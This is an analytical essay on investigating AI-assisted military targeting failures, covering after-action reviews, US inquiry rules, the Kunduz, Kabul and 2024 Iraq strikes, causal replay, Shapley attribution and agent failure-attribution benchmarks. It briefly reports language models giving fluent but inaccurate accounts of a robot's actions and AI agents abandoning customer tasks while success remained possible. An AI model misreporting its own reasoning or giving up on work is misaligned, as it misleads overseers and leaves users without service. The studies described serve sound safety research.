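Each part of the review gets harder when the detector is effectively one of the crew. The Army has published standards for what a tank crew should do, but there may be no agreed figure for how many hulks a detector may mistake for tanks, so the group can't say whether 11 out of 12 is a failure or the performance the supplier promised. The review also teaches the crew something new, but it doesn't change the detector they use the next morning. When the group asks "What should we do differently?", it therefore has to decide both what the crew will do tomorrow and what to ask of the supplier, who is usually not present.

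The biggest difficulty is finding out why the AI did what it did. A facilitator can ask an officer why he trusted the system, and others can challenge his answer, but a detector produces only boxes and scores. A language model can give an explanation, but it is unreliable even when the model has good records to work from. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its log files. Users found the explanations clear, but they were not consistently accurate. Others in the review notice when a soldier can't remember, because he tends to hesitate, but they get no such warning when a language model gives a false account fluently.

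### Experiments with an adapted review

A group at Oregon State University had human reviewers, rather than the AI, explain why things happened. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the group's method, called AAR/AI. A facilitator explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, and a human assessor writes down what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. The assessor then draws conclusions from all the decisions together. In two early studies without a control group, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that participants said the method helped them think logically about the AI, and that some could show the AI's predictions to be false.

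*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled test with 65 people who played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Each watched an AI lose a simplified version of StarCraft II. The game paused at two decisions, and each time a diagram showed some of the moves the AI had considered, what it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one fault, the AI predicted that its enemy would gain two soldiers of a certain type from a building that could make only one. A coin toss put 33 people in the AAR/AI group and 32 in a group that saw the same diagrams but answered fewer questions.

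The AAR/AI group found 23 per cent of the faults on average, about three times the others' 8 per cent. The paper's abstract says the group was almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The group also reported about twice as many problems, and 18 per cent of its reports were correct, against 12 per cent of the others'. This is a large gain from little more than a set of questions, though the group still missed more than three-quarters of the faults. The experiment also depended on a diagram of the AI's actual calculations, and a large language model has no comparably short list of options and odds to display.

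Gu and colleagues, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, built a tool for reviewing an exercise in which a person and an AI have 15 minutes to build a house together in the game Minecraft. Two videos, one from the person's viewpoint and one from the AI's, play side by side on a single timeline that marks the AI's decisions. A chat window beside them connects to the language model GPT-4. If the AI kept chopping wood when the person already had enough, the person can stop the video there and ask which phase of its plan the AI was in. GPT-4 receives the time on the video, a description of the mission and the event log, but not the video itself.

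The answer can therefore be no better than the log. One of the two AIs supplied with the tool follows a hand-written decision tree, and its log records which branch it took, so GPT-4 can find the actual reason for an action. The other AI is run by a language model. Its log contains the conversation and the commands, and GPT-4 would have to guess the reasons from those. The paper reports no participants or results, but it proposes a good test in which researchers would secretly introduce errors into the AI's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people using the tool could tell what was wrong.

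Dallas and colleagues had 66 subjects, mostly in their twenties, supervise two simulated driverless vehicles on a search. Subjects had to take the wheel when a vehicle stopped for help, correct it when it marked the wrong object, and count items in photographs as a distraction. After one mission, each subject had a review in one of three formats, then did a second mission. The new format, the virtual spectator interface, was a replay that showed the subject's own steering and braking, with coloured outlines marking hazards and whether the vehicle was driving itself. The researchers measured task performance and situation awareness, testing the latter by pausing the simulation to ask subjects what was happening and what would happen next.

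| Review format | Average gain in performance | Average gain in awareness | Gain in awareness among 28 subjects who began below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual spectator interface | 24% | 19% | 72% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 10% | 22% |
| Spoken description only | 20% | 20% | 42% |

Subjects improved overall, but the differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance. According to the abstract, the new interface improved awareness more than the other formats, yet across all the subjects a spoken description did just as well. The 72 per cent comes from a group of roughly nine people, and that comparison also fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.10). Nobody drove the second mission without a review, so practice alone might explain all of the improvement. In every format the experimenter also told subjects what they should have done, which is closer to a critique,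 and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli would probably not have counted it as a debrief.

These experiments best support the conclusion that structured questions help people find an AI's faults when they can see its real calculations. Nobody has yet shown that a better replay adds much.

### Language models on planning staffs

Military staffs have begun to use language models in exercises, but few have published data that a reviewer could use. In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model in four of five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys and the supplier's usage figures. Students used the model mostly in mission analysis, the early step in which planners work out what the task involves, and less as the plan took shape. They also preferred it for subjects they didn't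 know. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he was playing a logistics planner than when the question was about artillery. Students therefore relied on the model most where they were least able to spot its mistakes. The college did not measure the quality of the plans, so the trial is better evidence of how students used the model than of whether it helped.

AI can also help staff produce more than reviewers have time to check. In a staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages averaged 20 with a model's help, and one officer produced guidance in several fields, including some outside his or her expertise. The article presents this as a success, but a reviewer would have about seven times as much to read in the same amount of time.

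An AI-drafted order is easier to review if the staff keep the material it was drafted from. At the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division talked through a plan, and an AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order within half an hour, according to the Modern War Institute. The brigade finished three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Those times don't measure the quality of the orders, but a reviewer who has the transcript can compare it with the order and find any point that the tool dropped or invented.

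Breaking Defense (2026) reports on an April rotation at the same centre, possibly the same rotation. Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade gave each staff section its own chatbot but did not use AI to develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Bell said that language models "don’t really understand three-dimensional space". The results of an Air Force experiment called DASH 3 seem to conflict with his view. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best AI tool produced courses of action in under a minute and 97 per cent of them were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of theirs were viable. The tools may not have been language models, though, so Bell's view and the Air Force's results could both be right.

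### What an exercise leaves out

The DASH 3 figures also depend on the problem the organisers set. Breaking Defense reports that the scenario lay outside the participants' usual training. This probably hurt the people's performance more than the software's. The scenario tested one of the 13 steps in making a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the six AI tools was ready for operational use.

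Staged opponents can also make an AI look better than it is. If the opposing force brings the same dozen inflatable tanks to every exercise, a detector can learn to recognize those twelve, and the reviews will record steady progress against decoys. A real enemy would change its decoys as soon as they stopped working.

Many exercises also follow a script. Suppose the script has the enemy cross a river at 14:00 because the rest of the day's events depend on it. At noon the AI recommends moving the reserve to the crossing, and the staff agree. A real enemy might see the reserve arrive and cross somewhere else, but this one crosses on schedule and loses. Reviewers will credit the AI with a good recommendation, although the exercise showed only that it suited the script. A fairer test would be to run the same situation several times in a simulator against an opponent who is free to react.

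Small samples are also a problem. If a detector identifies 30 vehicles in an exercise without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 10 per cent, because a detector with that error rate would get all 30 right about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 to the 30th power).

Finally, observers usually see only what the staff see, the AI's final output. Suppose a planning tool displays three routes for a supply convoy, and the staff choose the best of them. The review finds nothing wrong, but the tool had discarded a safer fourth route because its map still marked a bridge as destroyed after engineers had repaired it. Only the tool's log records this, and the staff may have gone home by the time anyone reads it. A training centre could have one observer read the logs during the exercise and raise the missing route while the staff are still there to discuss it.

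## Official investigations after a failure in real operations

A strike that kills the wrong people can start several inquiries at once, each with its own rules about evidence and secrecy. Suppose the brigade that shelled the tractor was American and killed the farmer driving it. Intelligence analysts would assess the damage, a civilian-harm team would try to establish whether a US weapon had killed him, and the commander could appoint an officer to investigate. The US military also has safety investigations, which are the best at getting equipment changed, but this death probably wouldn't lead to one.

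| Inquiry | What it collects | Who may read it | Route to the system's designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | Imagery and intelligence on what the weapon hit | Cleared intelligence and operations staff | No direct route |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Reports of harm from any source, matched to records of strikes | The command and Pentagon offices; the public sees some results | Indirect, through lessons sent to the Pentagon |
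| Command investigation | Statements, documents and physical evidence | The commander and lawyers; the public may get a redacted copy | Only if the commander passes on a recommendation |
| Safety investigation | The same facts, plus confidential statements | People who need it to prevent accidents | Formal, through the office that manages the system |

### What each inquiry looks for

Battle damage assessment has three phases. If the target is a radar, analysts in the first phase look for physical damage, often in video from the attacking aircraft. In the second, they work out whether the radar can still function, and in the third, they estimate how its loss affects the enemy's air defences as a whole. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, describes the third phase as a review of all relevant imagery and intelligence, typically by the Defense Intelligence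 Agency.

The analysts start from the intended target in every phase, so they can confirm that a missile destroyed the building at the planned coordinates without noticing that the building was never military. The third phase is the most likely to expose such a mistake because it uses the most evidence, but commanders had still not ordered it four months after the Minab strike.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) requires analysts who see signs of civilian casualties to report them to a civilian harm assessment cell. The cell also takes reports from aid groups, journalists and the public, and looks for US operations close enough in time and place to explain the reported harm. It only has to decide whether a US operation "more likely than not" caused the harm, and it can do so without examining imagery. Nobody who took part in the strike may assess it, although the commander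 or a deputy approves the result.

If the staff can't match a report to any operation, they may recommend closing the case, so a gap in the strike records can end the inquiry at its first step. Otherwise, their own report should include lessons and recommendations, which the command passes to a Pentagon centre for civilian protection. RAND's *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* argues that these assessments help forces learn, though officials sometimes treat them as secondary to preventing harm.

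A commander orders a command investigation to find out who did what. The U.S. Army's *Administrative Investigations* (2017) describes the Army's version, which follows Army Regulation 15-6, as a commander's tool for collecting facts, making findings and obtaining recommendations. The commander need not accept the recommendations. A finding can damage a career, and the Department of the Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016), an edition of that regulation, gives majors and colonels a right to respond to adverse information about them. The investigating officer could recommend a change to the detector, but he is seldom an engineer and may stop investigating once he finds a point where a person should have checked.

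The sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019) provides a formal way for findings to reach designers. After a serious accident involving a weapon or an information system, the office that manages the system must analyse the hazards that contributed. The report must also recommend changes to the equipment, especially those that make human error less likely, and a competent authority must monitor corrective action until it is complete.

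That would suit the tractor strike well, but the instruction covers mishaps and excludes events whose outcome somebody intended. The gunners intended to destroy the vehicle, though they were wrong about what it was, so the strike probably doesn't count as a mishap. Friendly fire does, and it requires both a safety investigation and a legal one. So the inquiry best able to get the detector changed would open if the detector's error killed an American soldier, but probably not if it killed a farmer. An error that hurts nobody and damages nothing, such as most false detections in an exercise, is at most a near miss, which each service handles under its own rules.

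### Fault and candour

The people who design the fires officer's screen need to know why she approved the tractor as a target in 11 seconds. She may have stopped opening the pictures weeks earlier. Saying so would come close to admitting negligence, so she has good reason to keep quiet if the same inquiry also assigns blame.

Military aviation deals with this by holding two inquiries into the same accident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force accident investigation board works for months on a report that the public can read and commanders can use for discipline, while a safety investigation board looks for the root cause and tries to get lessons to the rest of the force as soon as possible. Under the Department of the Air Force's *DAFPD91-2* (2024), the safety inquiry takes priority unless investigators suspect that a crime caused the accident.

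Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality, but the promise must be explicit and on record, and they may not give it routinely to every witness. Once they have made the promise, nobody may use the statement to discipline anyone or to decide who pays damages. Kirtland Air Force Base explains that the same protection, known as safety privilege, covers the safety board's own analysis, so that investigators can be candid too. The safety board shares physical evidence and plain facts with a separate accident board, but nobody may investigate the same accident for both. If the witness repeats her account to the accident board, the second statement is not protected.

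The privilege has held up in court. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), an injured pilot was suing the maker of an ejection seat, and the company wanted the confidential statements from the safety inquiry. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could withhold them. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* treats that decision as the basis for the practice since then.

A promise of confidentiality protects operators less when the system keeps detailed logs of what they do. The Department of Defense instruction generally allows the release of animations that show only raw flight-recorder data, because they contain no analysis. By the same reasoning, the log of the officer's 11 seconds would go to both boards, and the privilege would cover only her explanation. She might still be readier to talk if the log was going to come out anyway, since 11 seconds looks worse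 without an explanation.

The supplier's engineers can also be witnesses, and one might admit in confidence that the company knew its training images showed hardly any wrecks. Contractors can read a board's findings if they have a specific safety purpose and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can't see confidential statements unless they are directly supporting the investigation. For example, the engineers who redesign the screen might learn from the findings that operators rarely opened the picture, but they couldn't read what the operators said about it.

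This candour depends on limiting who outside the military sees the results. In Congress, only the chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee can request a briefing, and neither may release what it contains. A safety centre can share a report more widely once it has removed the names, date, place and other identifying details. The instruction forbids release if the accident is so well known that removing these details would not disguise it.

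### What changed after Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. Its crew had meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites, and an equipment failure kept them from receiving updates in the air. When the coordinates pointed to an open field, they searched for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital. The command investigation blamed human error, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. Commanders took administrative action against 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Their remedies included loading protected sites into aircraft systems before take-off.

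On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a drone crew and analysts followed a white Toyota for hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack. The driver was an aid worker, and the missile strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the mistake largely to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes.

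The Department of Defense published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* a year later, in 2022. The plan refers to past investigations only in general terms, so the matches below are approximate.

| Problem or recommendation | Closest action in the 2022 plan |
|---|---|
| Kunduz: the crew lacked the list of protected sites | Feed information about civilians and civilian sites into command systems |
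| Kabul: guard against confirmation bias | Train staff to recognise it, and set up "red teams" to argue against the prevailing view of a target |
| Kabul: share information better during a strike | Review targeting guidance so that everyone involved has the same picture |
| Kabul: check more carefully for civilians | Put specialists on the civilian environment in each combatant command |

On paper, the Pentagon adopted all three of Said's recommendations. The plan also went beyond them in ways that matter for AI. Command systems were to save a digital record of operations for later investigations. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to check regularly whether old recommendations were still in effect and working, which few lessons-learned systems do. The plan also modeled civilian-harm assessments on safety investigations, although the 2023 rules that followed don't appear to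 offer witnesses the same confidentiality.

By late 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts, according to CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war. After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and shut the institutions, Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She gives no breakdown. Some of the Center of Excellence may still exist formally, because Congress had written it into law.

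Rules can also remain in force after the staff who carry them out are gone. A commander may still have a duty to guard against confirmation bias, but without a red team, nobody may be assigned to ask whether an apparent tank under the trees could be a tractor. The cuts also removed the staff who were supposed to check whether the remedies worked. The Kabul recommendations therefore probably never got beyond lessons identified.

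### The 2024 strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision from Project Maven had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence.

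Airwars and The Independent identified him in a joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), and asked the command whether AI was to blame. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The command declined to comment on the family's account that it had paid them no compensation.

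Airwars considers the two answers contradictory. Both could be true if the files don't record which software proposed a target, because investigators would then find no sign of AI whether or not it had played a part. In that case, the first answer is very weak evidence of whether AI was used. The question mark in Airwars' title is also justified, because the military has admitted killing al-Rawi but nobody has shown that Maven picked out the car.

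The civilian-harm process was unlikely to settle the question. Airwars, which has read hundreds of these assessments, reports that they have not looked into the technology behind the choice of target. An assessment cell can establish that an American missile killed someone without knowing how the target got onto the list. A partial remedy may already exist, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed with the product into the strike file, an investigator could tell within minutes whether AI had generated intelligence used for the strike.

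### Who should answer for a mistake

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that if AI did contribute to the Minab strike, the military as an institution should be held responsible, rather than the technology. She notes that people misidentified the targets in Kunduz and Kabul without a machine's recommendation. AI adds risks of its own and makes old ones worse, since bad data can now produce bad targets faster for people who are inclined to defer to the software. But a military can reduce most of these risks by designing the decision process well, and the Pentagon had begun a programme to do this before dismantling it.

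Crootof also argues that protecting civilians helps a force to fight. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both the lower harm and the greater success, so the research doesn't prove that protecting civilians helps missions succeed, but it does count against the view that it makes a force less effective.

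Her Vincennes example is weaker. She writes that the crew deferred to the Aegis system when it labelled Iran Air flight 655 a fighter, which doesn't fit the official finding that the equipment had worked. The case still supports her point about institutions, but it is poor evidence of automation bias.

Her legal argument is about accidents. She thinks nobody should face criminal charges if nobody acted wilfully, and a state is responsible under international law only for a wrongful act. An honest mistake can fall outside both criminal liability and state responsibility, which leaves the victims with no right to compensation and the military with little reason to change. She proposes new mechanisms to compensate civilians for wartime accidents, so that carelessness would at least cost the military something.

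Holding an institution responsible can also leave no individual accountable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejects the idea that Minab was a blameless mistake and calls on the United States to publish its findings and "discipline or prosecute those responsible". Deliberate or reckless violations of the laws of war can be war crimes. The case for punishment is strongest when someone knowingly skipped a safeguard, as Cohen's sources say senior commanders did before Minab. It is much weaker against the fires officer. If officers on every other shift approve targets just as fast, punishing her won't change the screen her replacement works from. Disciplining 16 people after Kunduz didn't prevent the Kabul strike, though nobody can know whether it prevented other mistakes.

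Commands argue for keeping findings secret because witnesses talk more freely in confidence and a detailed report can reveal intelligence sources. An inquiry may also need to be independent of the agencies involved. A US official told Cohen that this was why an independent investigation had to replace the third phase of damage assessment at Minab. These are good reasons to withhold names, statements and sources, but they don't justify keeping a known fault from units that are still choosing targets. The friendly-fire rules already let investigators who find something urgent send a warning to other forces once the combatant commander endorses it.

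Suppliers have the strongest protection, although a supplier is often the only party that can retrain the model. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified from product liability, so taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. Relatives of people who died on flight 655 sued the makers of Aegis as well as the government, and a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not. This defence could be harder to use for a detector, because a specification may set an overall accuracy without mentioning wrecks or tractors.

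The threat of a lawsuit would give suppliers a reason to collect better training images before anyone died, but it would also give their engineers a reason to keep quiet afterwards, the same problem that arose with the fires officer. Contracts may work better. The Pentagon could hold back payment until the supplier had fixed a fault, and require it to report errors and open its records to investigators. Even then, someone would first have to decide how much the supplier's model, the nine-day-old patrol report and the officer who approved the target each contributed to the failure.

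## Separating model, data and human causes

Reviewers sort the causes of an AI-assisted failure into three kinds because each kind has a different owner and remedy. A data cause means that the information that went into the system was wrong, missing or out of date. A model cause means that the software produced a wrong output from sound information. A human cause lies in what people did with the output, or in how others designed the screen, wrote the rules or trained the crew.

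Training data makes model and data causes hard to separate. The detector that took burnt-out hulks for working tanks had learned from badly labelled images, but the frames it received on the range were accurate. It is clearest to call this a model cause with a remedy in the dataset. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions in use, is also a model cause. A detector trained on summer imagery may fail in snow, and a reviewer who tests it on the supplier's summer pictures will not find the problem.

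Each kind can easily pass for another, as these invented cases show.

| What happens | What it looks like | Actual cause | A check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system recommends shelling a mortar position that the enemy left overnight | Model error | Stale data | Rerun with the current report |
| An operator selects the wrong aircraft because the display crowds two similar track numbers together | Careless operator | Poor display | Put other trained operators at the same screen |
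| A summary omits a patrol's warning about civilians | A patrol that never sent one | Model error | Compare the summary with the original |
| A detector labels sheds as trucks after a sergeant lowers its score threshold from 0.60 to 0.20 | Model error | Human setting | Rerun at the old threshold |

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, found the same confusion in a review of AI systems that write software. Many apparent model failures began elsewhere in the system. She also notes that a human reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence.

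Medicine also has to separate model, data and human causes. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) rejects the "false choice" between blaming the software and blaming the clinician. One of its illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug that can be dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. The label on the patient's pill bottle gave a daily dose, the AI followed the label, and a clinician could have accepted the AI's recommendation. The proposed remedies include a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes the drug, which would catch the mistake without a new model or a corrected label. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five such cases, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

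### The counterfactual test and replay

To test a suspected cause, an investigator asks whether the outcome would have changed if that factor alone had been different. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. It can miss a cause when another factor would have produced the same outcome. Suppose an old map and a mistaken informant both place an enemy headquarters in the same house, and troops shell it. Correcting either error alone would not have prevented the shelling, so neither passes the test. Investigators therefore also have to change factors in combination.

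Counterfactual replay reruns an event to test whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome. Engineers restore the inputs, software version and settings from the layered record, and first rerun the event with nothing changed. If that reproduces what happened, they change one factor and run it again. If the software's output varies by chance, as a language model's usually does, they run both the original and the changed setup many times and count the failures in each.

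Skipping the unchanged run is risky. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored copies of it. The simulation made software tools fail at random. The restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and at 20 points when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator. When it included that position, every copy matched the original. The final score never differed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

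Replay also has to start before the error affected events. If a false report made a platoon move, an investigator who corrects the report but starts the replay after the move is testing a situation that could not have arisen.

A person's decision is harder to rerun than software. The fires officer now knows that the vehicle was a tractor, so showing her the screen again wouldn't reveal much. Investigators need to test other officers who don't know the case, using the same display and about the same workload. The test estimates how likely a typical officer would have been to approve the target, which is not quite the same as what this officer would have done.

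### Replaying the tractor strike

Suppose the investigators take the detector's false label as given and ask why no later step caught it. They find three faults: the patrol report was nine days old (data), the language model left the report's date out of its summary (model), and the officer approved the target without opening the picture (human). They replay the case with fresh officers under all eight combinations of these faults, each either present or corrected, and count how often the strike goes ahead.

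| Faults present | Probability of the mistaken strike |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Data only | 0.10 |
| Model only | 0.02 |
| Human only | 0 |
| Data and model | 0.20 |
| Data and human | 0.60 |
| Model and human | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.80 |

An officer who skips the picture does no harm if the summary correctly tells her that farmers are working there, but if the report is out of date, skipping the picture removes the last check.

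With all three faults, the probability of failure is 0.80. Repairing the data alone lowers it by 0.70, to 0.10. Repairing the human check alone lowers it by 0.60, to 0.20, and repairing the model alone lowers it by 0.20, to 0.60. These reductions add up to 1.50, nearly twice the original probability, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. Most of the failures require both the stale report and the unopened picture. Repairing either one prevents them, so the same failures are counted in both reductions.

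Starting from a faultless system and adding each fault on its own doesn't help. The three faults then give 0.10, 0.02 and 0, which add up to only 0.12 because this method leaves out the effects of faults in combination.

The Shapley value is one way to make the shares add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. To apply it, the investigators introduce the faults one at a time and note how much each adds to the probability of failure. That amount depends on the order in which the faults are introduced, so they average it over all six orders.

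| Order of introduction | Data adds | Model adds | Human adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, model, human | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Data, human, model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model, data, human | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Model, human, data | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Human, data, model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Human, model, data | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.11** | **0.30** |

Before rounding, the averages sum to exactly 0.80.

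These figures are hard to obtain. With 50 officers for each combination, an estimate of 0.20 would be uncertain by about 0.11 either way, and testing all eight combinations would take 400 officers if each saw the case only once. A real inquiry would probably test two or three combinations and estimate the rest.

Shapley values are also the wrong guide to what to repair first. If the brigade can make only one repair, it should compare what would remain after each. Fresh reports would leave the least, at 0.10, while retraining the language model would leave 0.60.

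### What the shares do not settle

The division depends on which faults the investigators list. Suppose they add the detector's false label as a fourth fault, and that nobody would have proposed the target without it. The same calculation now gives the detector about 0.29, the stale report 0.25, the officer 0.20 and the language model 0.07. The officer's figure falls by a third, though her actions are the same. A supplier who can influence the list could therefore change the figures substantially without disputing any of the replays.

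The shares also don't show who had a duty to act, who could have foreseen the harm, or who had the power to prevent it. The data fault has the largest share, but the patrol may have written an accurate report and had no order to go back. The officer's 0.30 should be judged differently if she had 40 targets waiting than if she had only one. An engineer who knew about the missing dates and hid the problem might deserve the most blame, even though the model's share is the smallest. Judging blame requires evidence about what people knew, what orders they had and what resources were available to them, which a replay doesn't provide.

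### Whether software can find the cause

Replay takes a lot of resources, so a language model that could identify the cause from the log would be useful. Researchers have tested this mostly on logs from AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by searching, running software or passing work to other agents. The tasks are civilian, but a military planning tool built the same way would produce similar logs.

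The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 per cent of the time. It identified the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, only 14.2 per cent of the time. Human readers labelled the logs after the fact, so the reference answers are themselves judgements.

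Its 2026 successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs and a more reliable answer key. The researchers replayed a successful run up to a chosen step, inserted one error, and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. The inserted error therefore caused each failure.

Even so, a good score on it may not mean that a model can diagnose failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three general-purpose language models 311 runs in which an agent played a text-based household game. The models found the faulty step 56 to 59 per cent of the time, well above 14.2 per cent. But a simple program that scored the words of each step separately found the error every time. In these runs the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last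 step with any reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time.

Xu and Gao then trained two smaller models on these runs, which also scored almost perfectly. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The general-purpose models lost at most 9 points, so they were probably doing some real checking.

Real failures also do not always have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures by AI agents that handled airline and retail customers. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of them (11.1 per cent). In most of the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible. By convention, the label then goes at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always named the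 last step, whatever the steps contained, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. An officer who never opens a picture creates a similar difficulty, because the log has no entry for something she didn't do.

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 270 real failures by agents that worked through screens or in simulated physical settings. In one, the agent misread a grade B on a worksheet as an A, and 49 steps later it applied a full allowance instead of 80 per cent. The best combination of model and tools scored 39 out of 100 for locating errors and 36 for classifying them, but 76 for citing evidence. That would be awkward in an inquiry, because a well-cited diagnosis is persuasive even when it points to the wrong step. The system's explanations of how errors spread were also mostly plausible, scoring 85 for support in the record, but they named few of the steps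 that human annotators had identified.

More detailed diagnoses also helped only slightly. When agents received the correct answer and tried again, they succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time with a brief diagnosis and 31.9 per cent with a detailed one.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp draw the strictest conclusion. They argue that reading a finished log cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it, so anyone who attributes a failure to something earlier in the run should change it and rerun the agent, or use a method already validated against such reruns. They also want researchers to report how closely an unchanged replay matched the original, and they found no existing method that does. For a strike inquiry, a sensible compromise is to use a language model to identify possible causes from the log, then confirm them by replay where possible. The newest models may identify better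 candidates, but replay would still be needed to confirm them.

### Automation bias

Logs and replays can make automation bias look like carelessness. The bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm, even when they are working hard and have good intentions.

Replay can measure the label's effect. Suppose 50 officers see the drone picture without a label, and 45 correctly call the vehicle a tractor. Another 50 see it labelled "tank", and only 25 call it a tractor. The label has lowered the success rate from 90 to 50 per cent. If the officers were simply careless or badly trained in recognition, both groups would have done poorly. The result suggests changing the display, for example by asking for the officer's own identification before showing the detector's.

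The bias gets worse when errors are rare, because long stretches of correct output give people little reason to stay alert. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an Army general describing an air-defence crew's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, came to doubt that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system. In his view, giving such a system to a poorly trained crew makes it fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

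### Looking beyond the last person

System-level accident analysis starts with the last person's mistake and works outwards. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, and asks which controls should have kept the system within safe limits and why they didn't. Both approaches lead investigators to people far from the event, such as the official who cut a training course or the engineer who chose a default setting.

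In the tractor case, an investigator would list everything that should have stopped the strike: the detector's threshold, the patrol schedule, the date in the summary, the picture and the officer's judgement. The investigator would then ask why each one failed and who could have strengthened it. A long list of contributing factors can spread responsibility across so many people that nobody is obliged to act, so each factor needs a named owner, as NATO's process requires for remedies.

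### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, but it classified objects and recommended or started attacks, and its crews had about as much time to think as the fires officer. Faults in the software's rules, in its inputs and in people's preparation all contributed to the shootdowns.

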